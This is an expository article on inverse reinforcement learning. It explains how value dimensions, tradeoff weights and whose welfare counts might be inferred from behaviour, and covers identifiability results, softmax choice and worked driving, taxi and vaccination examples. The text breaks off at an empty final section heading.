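# Inferring the structure of values from behaviour: dimensions, tradeoff weights and whose welfare counts

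## From a single reward to dimensions, weights and bearers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from its observed behaviour in a known environment. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and its reward is a number representing how much it gains from a given action in a given situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in their survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, that control engineers posed a problem closely related to IRL in the 1960s and that economists have their own version.

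Most IRL methods return a single number for each situation, but people usually describe their values in more detail. A driver who keeps to a slow, quiet road may care about safety, fuel or a nervous passenger, and a single number for the road does not distinguish these motives. Recovering the structure of the driver's values means finding out which separate values produce the behaviour, how the driver trades them off, whether they interact, and whose welfare they concern.

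### States, policies and rewards

Suppose a driver has to cross a city. The state is the road segment the car is on, and the actions are the segments the driver can turn into at the next junction. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. On a road map, a left turn simply leads to the street on the left, but in other environments the next state can also depend on chance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one trip.

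The last part of the model is the reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. If the reward for each segment is minus the minutes spent on it, a driver who maximises the sum takes the fastest route. For tasks with no natural end, modellers usually add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. States, actions, transitions, discount factor and reward make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

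The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the inverse problem in 1998. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment, the task is to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Abbeel and Ng (2004) illustrate a practical motive for this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A motorway driver balances following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane, among other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe that they could write down the right weights for these factors.

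### Three early methods

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. To choose among the rewards that fit, they used a heuristic that prefers one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. The difficulty they faced is one of identifiability. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would fix it uniquely, up to harmless changes such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

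Abbeel and Ng avoided the difficulty. They described each state by a list of features, such as whether the car has just hit something, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Two policies with the same expected discounted total of each feature then earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the expert's advantage falls below a set tolerance. The resulting policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, but Abbeel and Ng note that the algorithm need not recover that reward. The method is therefore adequate for building a car that drives well but of little help in learning what the expert values.

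Matching feature totals still does not determine a single distribution over trajectories, because many different mixtures of behaviour have the same totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the totals require. Under this distribution, the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. They fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On held-out trips, its most likely route overlapped with the real one for about 79 per cent of the distance, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress and fuel, but the weights they learned were for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. A high penalty on a type of turn could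 reflect danger, delay or annoyance, and the fitted weights do not distinguish between these.

### A vector of rewards

Keeping an agent's concerns apart requires a vector of rewards. Each state and action receives one number for each value dimension, that is, each separate thing the agent cares about. The function that assigns the scores on a dimension is called its grounding. An aggregation function combines the scores into one overall score, and the agent prefers the option with the highest overall score.

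*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a driver who has two routes to the same place and two value dimensions, efficiency and sustainability. Efficiency is measured by travel time and sustainability by fuel consumption. Both are costs, so scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The driver's tradeoff weights, which set how much a unit of one dimension counts against a unit of the other, are 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability.

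| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although it is worse on efficiency, which has twice the weight of sustainability. The highway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency but 0.8 higher on sustainability, and twice 0.3 is less than 0.8. The choice would change only if the weight on efficiency were more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, times the weight on sustainability.

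A single choice reveals little about the driver's weights. An observer who knows the scores, and who assumes that the driver adds them up without error, learns only that the ratio of the weights is at most 2.67. A driver who cared only about fuel would have taken the same route. The observer learns this much only because both routes are undominated, meaning that neither has an alternative that is at least as good on every dimension and better on one. If the highway had been faster as well as cleaner, the driver would have chosen it under any pair of positive weights, and the observer would have learned nothing about the tradeoff.

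Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the efficiency scores are in hours. In minutes they become −108 for the city centre and −126 for the highway. If the weights stay at (2, 1), the totals are −218 and −253.2, so the city route now has the higher total, though neither the roads nor the driver has changed. To describe the same driver in minutes, the weight on efficiency has to fall from 2 to 1/30. A reader who ignored the units would then conclude that the driver hardly cares about time. So "efficiency matters twice as much" describes an exchange rate between two units, and weights from two studies, or for two people, are comparable only if the scores behind them share a scale. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect the choices of an agent that always takes the best option, so (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) yield the same choices everywhere.

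### Four unknowns

In the example, the reader knows everything about the driver in advance, but an observer who starts from behaviour has to infer the value dimensions and their groundings, the tradeoff weights, the form of the aggregation function, and the bearers.

Groundings are easy to overlook because people who use the same word for a value may disagree about what it measures. Fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of the workload to another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that someone has already listed the relevant values and that a society broadly agrees on how to score them, so individuals differ only in their weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a similar division, in which experts share the same features but have private weights. Sharing a grounding makes people comparable,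 but if two drivers mean different things by "safety", their disagreement can be mistaken for a difference in how much they care about safety.

The form of the aggregation function is a separate matter from the weights. In a weighted sum, an extra minute lowers a trip's score by the same amount whether the trip is clean or dirty. An interaction term, which depends on two or more value dimensions jointly, removes that restriction, so a trip that is both slow and wasteful might be worse than the sum of its two faults. The weighted sum is popular partly because it is convenient. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues show that, with a weighted sum, aggregating the totals of a whole trajectory gives the same answer as aggregating at each step and adding up. A single ordinary reward function can therefore replace the vector, and standard algorithms apply. It also follows that a driver who combines two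 values in a weighted sum behaves exactly like a driver with one suitably chosen reward.

When objectives aren't combined by a weighted sum, it also matters when they are combined. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), the aggregation function multiplies two objectives. One action leads with equal probability to a state that gives rewards of (3, 0) at every step or to one that gives (0, 3), while the other always leads to (1, 1). The gamble averages 1.5 on each objective, so it has the higher product if the rewards are averaged across runs first. But any single run of the gamble gives zero on one objective, so the safe action is better if the function is applied to each run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between applying the function to the average of many runs, to each complete run, and at each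 step. These are equivalent for a weighted sum but can favour different policies otherwise.

A bearer, in the narrow sense, is a person, group or animal whose welfare enters the agent's values. Moral philosophers also use the word more widely, for anything that has value, including a painting or a state of affairs. A bearer can be a component of the reward vector, just as a value dimension can. Mertens and colleagues give an example in which an employer assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic exposure, and each worker's dose is one component of the reward. More skilled workers absorb less. Ignoring the example's random variation, an employer who wants the smallest total dose would put the most skilled worker on the most toxic task every day, which gives that worker 525 units in a 30-day month. An employer who cares most about the worst-exposed worker could have the two most skilled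 workers swap tasks on eight of the days. The highest individual dose then falls to 444, while the total rises from 1,065 to 1,119. The two employers care about the same three people and the same kind of harm, but use different aggregation functions.

### Noisy choices and two kinds of data

Real drivers do not always take the best route, and a model that assumes they do is contradicted by a single mistake. The usual solution is softmax choice, which gives each option with value V a probability proportional to exp(βV), where β measures how consistently the agent picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that varying β between zero and infinity takes the model from completely random choice to deterministic optimal choice. For the two routes, whose totals differ by 0.2, the highway has a probability of 50 per cent when β is 0, about 55 per cent when β is 1 and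 about 88 per cent when β is 10. Doubling both weights and halving β changes none of these figures, so choices reveal only the product of the reward's scale and β. A driver with strong preferences who chooses inconsistently can therefore have the same choice probabilities as a driver with milder preferences who chooses more consistently.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form of the Boltzmann choice rule from two conditions: better options are more likely to be chosen, and the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their values, regardless of what else is available. With three options, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. The odds must therefore multiply when the value differences add, which is only possible if they are an exponential function of the value difference.

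The condition about other options fails when options resemble one another. If a second highway opens with the same scores as the existing one, and β is 1, the predicted share of the city route drops from 45 to 29 per cent. But a driver who regards the two highways as one option would have no reason to take the city route less often. A related problem is that the predictions depend on what counts as an option. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths, two of which share their first turn. Softmax over whole paths gives each a probability of one third, whereas softmax at each junction gives the separate path a half and the other two a quarter each.

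Softmax also has a psychological reading. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it as the description that assumes the least about a person who settles for a good enough reward on average, with β falling as the person becomes easier to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that such noise cannot cover all the ways in which people fall short of the best action. If a driver underestimates traffic every morning, the error can only be explained in the model by chance or by the driver's values.

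IRL traditionally learns from demonstrations, which are trajectories the agent itself produced. In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two trajectories and says which is better. Under softmax choice, both kinds of data make candidate weights more or less probable, and as β grows, both become inequalities on the weights. For instance, preferring the highway to the city centre means that 0.8 times the weight on sustainability is at least 0.3 times the weight on efficiency.

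Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how far demonstrations and comparisons each narrow the possible weights in a simulated environment. With five of each, demonstrations narrowed them more, because every demonstrated step ranks the chosen action above all the others available, while a comparison supplies a single inequality. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed them more, because they can rank any two trajectories, including bad ones that a competent agent would never produce. Even unlimited data from one environment left some ambiguity about the weights.

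### Predicting choices in new situations

The ambiguity is harmless when summarising past trips, since any model that fits will do, but it matters when something changes. Suppose roadworks lower the highway's efficiency score from −2.1 to −2.3, and consider three models of the driver, where x is efficiency and y is sustainability. The model with the xy term adds an extra penalty for trips that are both slow and wasteful.

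| Aggregation function | Choice before the roadworks | Choice after the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | Highway (−5.4 against −5.6) | City centre (−5.6 against −5.8) |
| x + y | Highway (−3.3 against −3.8) | Highway (−3.5 against −3.8) |
| 2x + y − xy | Highway (−7.92 against −9.2) | Highway (−8.56 against −9.2) |

All three models fit the record equally well. The two weighted sums differ in their weights. The models 2x + y and 2x + y − xy have the same weights on x and y, but their predictions can differ because the second has an interaction term. The record can also fail to show whose welfare the driver values. If the driver has always carried a passenger, concern for the driver's own time and concern for the passenger's time predict the same trips until the driver travels alone.

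Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that even when behaviour is modelled with a single reward, different rewards can explain the same behaviour but induce different optimal policies in a new environment. This is true even if the observer knows the old policy exactly. They divide existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits, which may be the wrong one. Others guard against the worst reward that fits, which can make them too cautious. The rest average over the rewards that fit. Averaging needs a prior, a judgement about which rewards are likely before any behaviour is observed, and a neutral prior is hard to find. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious choice, treating all rewards within a fixed range as equally likely, already makes some policies more probable than others.

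## Theorems on what behaviour reveals about a reward

Researchers have mostly worked out, mathematically, how far unlimited data on an agent's behaviour can narrow down its reward when the agent has a single total reward. Their results also apply to the parts of a reward, because an observer who cannot determine the total cannot determine the value dimensions behind it without extra assumptions about those dimensions.

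Some ambiguity about a reward remains however much behaviour is observed. Any constant reward, including zero, fits every policy, and multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them either, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states describe the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call these cases representational unidentifiability and compare the choice of scale to the choice between dollars and cents. A more serious problem, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards differ in substance but lead to the same behaviour in the environments the observer has tried. More observation can remove this ambiguity.

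### What a softmax policy leaves open

An agent that always takes the best action shows only which action is best. A softmax agent also shows how much worse the other actions are, because it takes an action less often the worse that action is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions could produce a given softmax policy.

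Their agent receives its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, weighted by a number λ that corresponds to 1/β in softmax choice. Let r(s,a) be the reward, v(s) the discounted total that the agent expects from state s onwards (bonus included), and E[v(s′)] the average of v over the states that may come next. The agent takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)) / λ),

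where subtracting v(s) makes the probabilities in each state sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The term λ log π(a|s) comes directly from the behaviour. It is close to zero for actions the agent nearly always takes and strongly negative for those it rarely takes. An observer does not see v(s), the value the agent expects from state s onward, or γE[v(s′)], the part of that value that lies beyond the next step.

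The observer can choose any v, one number per state, and compute a reward from the formula. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent with this reward would have exactly those values and follow exactly the observed policy. They show that the largest gap across states between the agent's true values and the chosen ones is at most γ times itself, and the smallest is at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the largest gap can't be positive and the smallest can't be negative, so the gap is zero everywhere. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the last probability in each state follows from the others, and this leaves the n values of v free to choose.

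Suppose a taxi driver works from two ranks, one at a station and one at an airport. At each step the driver either waits or drives to the other rank. Wherever the taxi is, the driver has an 80 per cent chance of picking the option that ends at the station. With λ at 1 and γ at 0.5, all three rewards in the table produce this policy. The last three columns give the probability of picking the station option at different discount factors.

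| Reward | At station: wait, leave | At airport: wait, leave | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 1.39, 0 | 0, 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Location | 2.77, 2.77 | 0, 0 | 50% | 80% | 92% |
| Fare | 0, −3.39 | 0.61, 4.00 | 97% | 80% | 45% |

Under the destination reward, the driver likes any choice that ends at the station. Under the location reward, the driver likes being at the station and does not care about the choice itself. Under the fare reward, the driver earns a good fare on leaving the airport, pays to drive back out empty, and slightly prefers waiting at the airport. No number of trips at γ = 0.5 would distinguish these motives. Each corresponds to a different choice of v. The station is worth the same as the airport under the destination reward, 2.77 more under the location reward and 4 less under the fare reward.

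Algorithms that return a single reward rely on an assumption to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Cao and colleagues argue that maximum entropy IRL in effect assumes v is the same in every state, which amounts to treating the demonstrator as short-sighted. In the taxi example, that assumption yields the destination reward.

### A second discount factor or environment

The three motives predict different choices once the driver's patience changes. With γ at 0, the driver ignores the future, so the location reward gives no reason to prefer either option and the driver picks each 50 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.9, the fare reward makes the airport slightly more attractive than the station. One extra observation of this kind determines the difference between the two values of v, and therefore the reward up to a constant.

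A change in the roads can serve the same purpose. Suppose roadworks send the taxi back to the rank where it started, whichever option the driver picks. Both options then lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards affect the driver's choices, which match the γ = 0 column.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result by writing the formula for r once for each policy and subtracting. This cancels the shared reward and leaves one linear equation for each state and action, whose only unknowns are the two sets of values. With enough actions that lead to different places, the equations usually have one solution, up to a constant. If the actions make too little difference to where the agent goes, other solutions remain. The equations can also be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. The theorem requires the observer to know λ and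 the reward to stay the same across both settings. If λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is again undetermined.

A deadline can replace the second environment. Near the end of a shift, a driver's choices depend more on immediate rewards because little time remains. Cao and colleagues give an example with three places, where A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. Over seven steps, one route visits A, B and C 4, 3 and 0 times, another 3, 2 and 2 times, and another 3, 3 and 1 times. No route's counts are a weighted sum of the other two routes' counts, so the routes give three independent equations for the three unknown values. The observer must still know what the agent gains at the deadline and assume that the reward does not change during the shift.

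The observer can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the taxi example, this assumption leaves only the location reward, even with a single discount factor. In general, though, there may be no state-only reward that fits the policy, and even when there is one, the observed behaviour is not evidence that the assumption is true.

### Choosing environments to narrow the reward

If environments differ in how much they reveal about a reward, an experimenter should choose them carefully. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can change the environment's transitions at will and observe an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. In each remaining state, the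 agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. A binary search finds the α at which the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. For 100 states and an accuracy of one hundredth of the scale, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven for the gambles, which run in all states at once.

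Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also study mazes in which the experimenter can only add or remove walls. In one maze, the agent takes the shortest path to a square x and passes through a square y on the way. It may care only about x, or it may also find y rewarding, but less so. Its behaviour in a second maze shows that y is rewarding in itself. In a third, it goes to y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which bounds the ratio of the two rewards.

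Their algorithm picks the maze that is guaranteed to cut the volume of the set of rewards that still fit the observed behaviour the most. They tested it in simulation on a 10 by 10 grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and standard method had an error above 5 on at least one square, too large to distinguish the squares reliably. Using the algorithm to choose several mazes recovered the rewards well. The approach assumes that the agent plans perfectly in every new maze, which is a lot to assume of a mouse or a person.

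### What comparisons leave open

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action, but not on what happens next. In the roadworks example, the destination driver therefore keeps the reward for setting off towards the station even though the taxi never arrives. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) let the reward depend on the next state as well. They catalogue what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward in a fixed environment. Two changes to the reward account for most of this ambiguity.

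Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. When the discounted rewards are summed along an endless trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the first state. This remainder is the same for every trajectory from that state, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. The free v in Cao and colleagues' formula plays the same role as Φ.

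Redistribution moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. Suppose the drive to the airport runs into a traffic jam half the time. One driver loses 4 units of reward in a jam and nothing on a clear road, while another loses 4 on a clear road and nothing in a jam. Both expect to lose 2, so they make the same choices.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open |
|---|---|
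| An optimal policy that shows all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| A softmax policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Trajectories from a softmax policy | The same, plus rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Softmax comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, plus rewards for unreachable steps |
| Softmax comparisons of trajectory fragments | Only rewards for impossible steps |
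| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments more |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | As for softmax comparisons of whole trajectories, plus the scale |

Fragments reveal more than whole trajectories because they can begin and end anywhere, so the shaping terms no longer cancel. One can even compare a single step with no step. Noisy comparisons also reveal more than error-free ones, because the error rate of a softmax judge shows how much better one fragment is than another, not only which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. If a judge erred from tiredness or inattention, the error rates would reveal little about the rewards.

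Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two data sources narrows down the possible rewards more than using either alone, provided neither already contains all the information in the other. They suggest gathering data from several environments instead, because most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward when the environment is fixed.

All the reward functions that fit a softmax policy have the same optimal policies in the environment where it was observed, but their optimal policies can differ in a new one. If the chance of a jam rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the driver who hates jams expects to lose 3.6 units on the way to the airport, and the driver who hates clear roads only 0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment has different transition probabilities, any expected reward can be produced by some reward function that fits the old behaviour.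 Cao and colleagues avoid this problem only because their reward function doesn't depend on the next state. Few observers would believe that a driver hates clear roads, but they rule this out from what they already believe about people rather than from the driver's behaviour.

### When the observer has the wrong model

In all these results, the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the observer is wrong about this.

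An observer who assumes softmax choice but has the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the reward. Any other error can make the ranking wrong. If the observer needs only the optimal policies, the softmax assumption works for any agent that gives every action some chance and takes the best ones most often. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error. Under all the standard models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can give the wrong optimal policy.

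Using a reward at a different discount factor is just as risky, even if the observer's model was right. In the taxi table, rewards that lead to the same choice of rank at γ = 0.5 lead to different choices at γ = 0.9. Skalse and Abate show that, however small the change in discount factor, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart as their distance measure allows. The only exception is an environment where actions make no difference.

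These results describe worst cases over all possible rewards, so they do not show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate note that one of their negative results, about small errors in the observed policy, depends on rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

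The models so far discount exponentially, by the same factor γ at every step, but behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t) on a reward t steps away, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. The person can go home, for a reward of 0, instead of buying or exercising. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

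People with the same reward and discount function can behave differently, depending on how they handle this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never buys. An observer who assumes exponential discounting would have to attribute the naive person's purchase to chance or to a liking for memberships.

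Even an observer with the right model generally cannot learn enough from behaviour in one environment to find the best policy under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove this for softmax versions of all three types, even with unlimited observation. The result holds in nearly every environment of limited length, unless the person weighs the next step against the present one exactly as the exponential discounter would. An adviser who wanted to help the gym member act more patiently therefore could not work out the right plan from the member's behaviour alone.

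### Rational and anti-rational agents

The observer may know nothing about how the agent plans. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly and ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced it.

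Any reward can be part of such a pair. The taxi driver may be rational with reward R, or anti-rational with reward −R, always acting to minimise −R. Another planner follows the observed policy whatever the reward, so the reward may be zero everywhere. Yet another maximises only the reward at the present step, which is 1 for whatever the driver actually does. Observing the driver in a new environment would not distinguish the rational driver from the anti-rational one, because minimising −R and maximising R always lead to the same action.

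Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits the policy can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs, such as the one whose planner ignores its reward, need little more than a description of the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. Turning (planner, R) into its anti-rational counterpart takes only two minus signs, so those two pairs are about equally simple.

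Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. This part is a conjecture, and a critic could reply that goals and biases are the most compact way to describe what people do. Even then, the accepted explanation would at best be about as simple as the degenerate pairs, and simplicity would still not rule out −R. The argument needs a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the preferred answer is the shortest program, but that would mean choosing the answer in advance.

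The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, adds that two theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever anyone observes. Either theory will do for prediction, but the choice matters for helping the driver, because a helper who maximised −R would serve the driver as badly as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is acting irrationally. The fairly weak assumption that the agent takes its best actions more often than the others in every state is enough to exclude the anti-rational driver. If every action also has a nonzero probability, the softmax model finds the right optimal policies exactly when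 this assumption holds. The assumption allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, such as those of the naive gym member, who usually goes home when the original plan was to exercise.

Additional data can replace some of the assumptions. One approach uses tasks where people's rewards are already known to train a model of how they plan, and then uses that model to infer their rewards in other tasks. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried learning the planning model and the rewards in separate steps in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties. Someone must also specify the rewards in the training tasks and assume that people plan the same way in other tasks. Self-reports of values are useful evidence too, but the observer then needs a model of how people answer questions as well as one of how they act. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that answers change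 with the order of the questions, and that some people revise their view of what is rational after hearing an argument.

### Basic and instrumental values

Even an observer with the right model may not know whether a person values something for itself or for what it leads to. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) discusses Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination only to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx calls her dislike of flu a more basic value and her wish to be vaccinated an instrumental one. An IRL algorithm might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

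De Font-Reaulx proposes that the total value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes, as the person sees it, to the expected value of other outcomes. Suppose Miriam thinks that the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10 to 4 per cent, and that having flu is 100 units worse than not having it. If vaccination has no intrinsic value for her, its total value is 0.06 × 100, or 6 units. A person who did not mind flu but valued vaccination intrinsically at 6 units would give it the same total value.

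The two invariances from Skalse and colleagues turn one of these people into the other. If we ignore discounting, shaping moves Miriam's expected losses from flu to the moment of the decision. That gives her 6 units for the vaccination, and the remaining rewards for catching or avoiding flu average out at zero. Redistribution then sets both to zero. We therefore cannot tell which of the two people Miriam is from her choices in one environment, however many we observe. De Font-Reaulx blames the neglect of instrumental values on the habit of representing human values as simple utility functions. This is a fair criticism of how people read the output of IRL, but the formalism distinguishes between a reward r and an expected total v. The harder problem is that behaviour in a fixed environment does not show how to divide a person's motives between r and v.

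A change of environment separates the two explanations if it alters how much the vaccine reduces risk. Raising the vaccine's price does not help, since both people would pay up to 6 units. If a new strain makes the vaccine useless, its value to Miriam falls to zero, while the person who likes vaccination still values it at 6. A free pill with the same protection would also make the vaccine worthless to Miriam. If an outbreak doubles both risks, to 20 and 8 per cent, the vaccine's value to Miriam rises to 12, while the other person still values it at 6.

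All these tests require that Miriam knows about the change, since her choices depend on what she believes about the vaccine. An observer who wrongly thinks she has heard about the new strain will conclude from her continued vaccinations that she likes vaccination for its own sake. Each test also rules out only one reason for getting vaccinated. Miriam may want the vaccination partly to protect a grandparent or to satisfy an employer, and the observer would need a separate change to test each of these reasons.

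De Font-Reaulx's main proposal is to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. People do this constantly. For example, De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, without having seen the cousin react to one, because a scorpion threatens the health and bodily integrity that nearly everyone values. This kind of inference extends to outcomes that nobody has faced before, for which there are no past choices to analyse.

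It can also help to divide a known total. If the observer already knows how much Miriam dislikes flu and what she believes about the vaccine, the formula predicts that she will pay up to 6 units. If she pays 9, the other 3 must come from an intrinsic liking or from some further purpose. But an estimate of how much she dislikes flu is subject to the same ambiguities if it comes from her other choices, and it may be wrong about Miriam if it comes from knowledge of people in general. The method also assumes that she reasons sensibly from ends to means, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If Miriam gets vaccinated out of habit, the observer will wrongly infer that she fears flu.

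## Separating value dimensions from their weights

Suppose an observer knows an agent's total reward exactly, with no doubt about reward shaping or the agent's rationality, and knows that this reward is a weighted sum of scores on separate value dimensions. The observer still can't tell what the dimensions are, because the same total can be split in infinitely many ways.

Let φ be the list of scores on the value dimensions and w the list of tradeoff weights. The total reward is wᵀφ, the sum of each score times its weight. An invertible matrix M mixes the scores reversibly. If we replace φ with Mφ and wᵀ with wᵀM⁻¹, the total is wᵀM⁻¹Mφ, which still equals wᵀφ. A simple case is converting one score from hours to minutes, where M only rescales that score.

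The driver in the two-route example has weights of 2 on efficiency (x) and 1 on sustainability (y). Suppose another driver has weights of 1 and 2. We can describe both drivers' values using either x and y or the mixtures x + y and x − y. With the mixtures, the first driver's weights are (1.5, 0.5) and the second driver's are (1.5, −0.5).

| Route | x | y | x + y | x − y | First driver's total | Second driver's total |
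|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −3.8 | 0.2 | −5.6 | −5.8 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −4.5 |

On the highway, for example, the first driver's total is 1.5 × (−3.3) + 0.5 × (−0.9), or −5.4, as before. But the two descriptions explain the drivers' disagreement differently. In terms of x and y, both drivers want quick, clean trips and differ only in how much they care about each quality. In terms of the mixtures, they agree completely about one value and are directly opposed on the other. Their choices depend only on the totals, so no choice could show which explanation is right.

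*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in models of how people rate language models' answers. Such a model represents each answer as a long list of numbers and learns a set of dimensions that all raters share, plus weights for each rater. A suitable choice of M can make a learned dimension resemble "helpfulness" as much or as little as one likes without changing any prediction. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only each rater's total reward and the total reward under a shared set of population weights, because neither total depends on M.

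### What several people's rewards add

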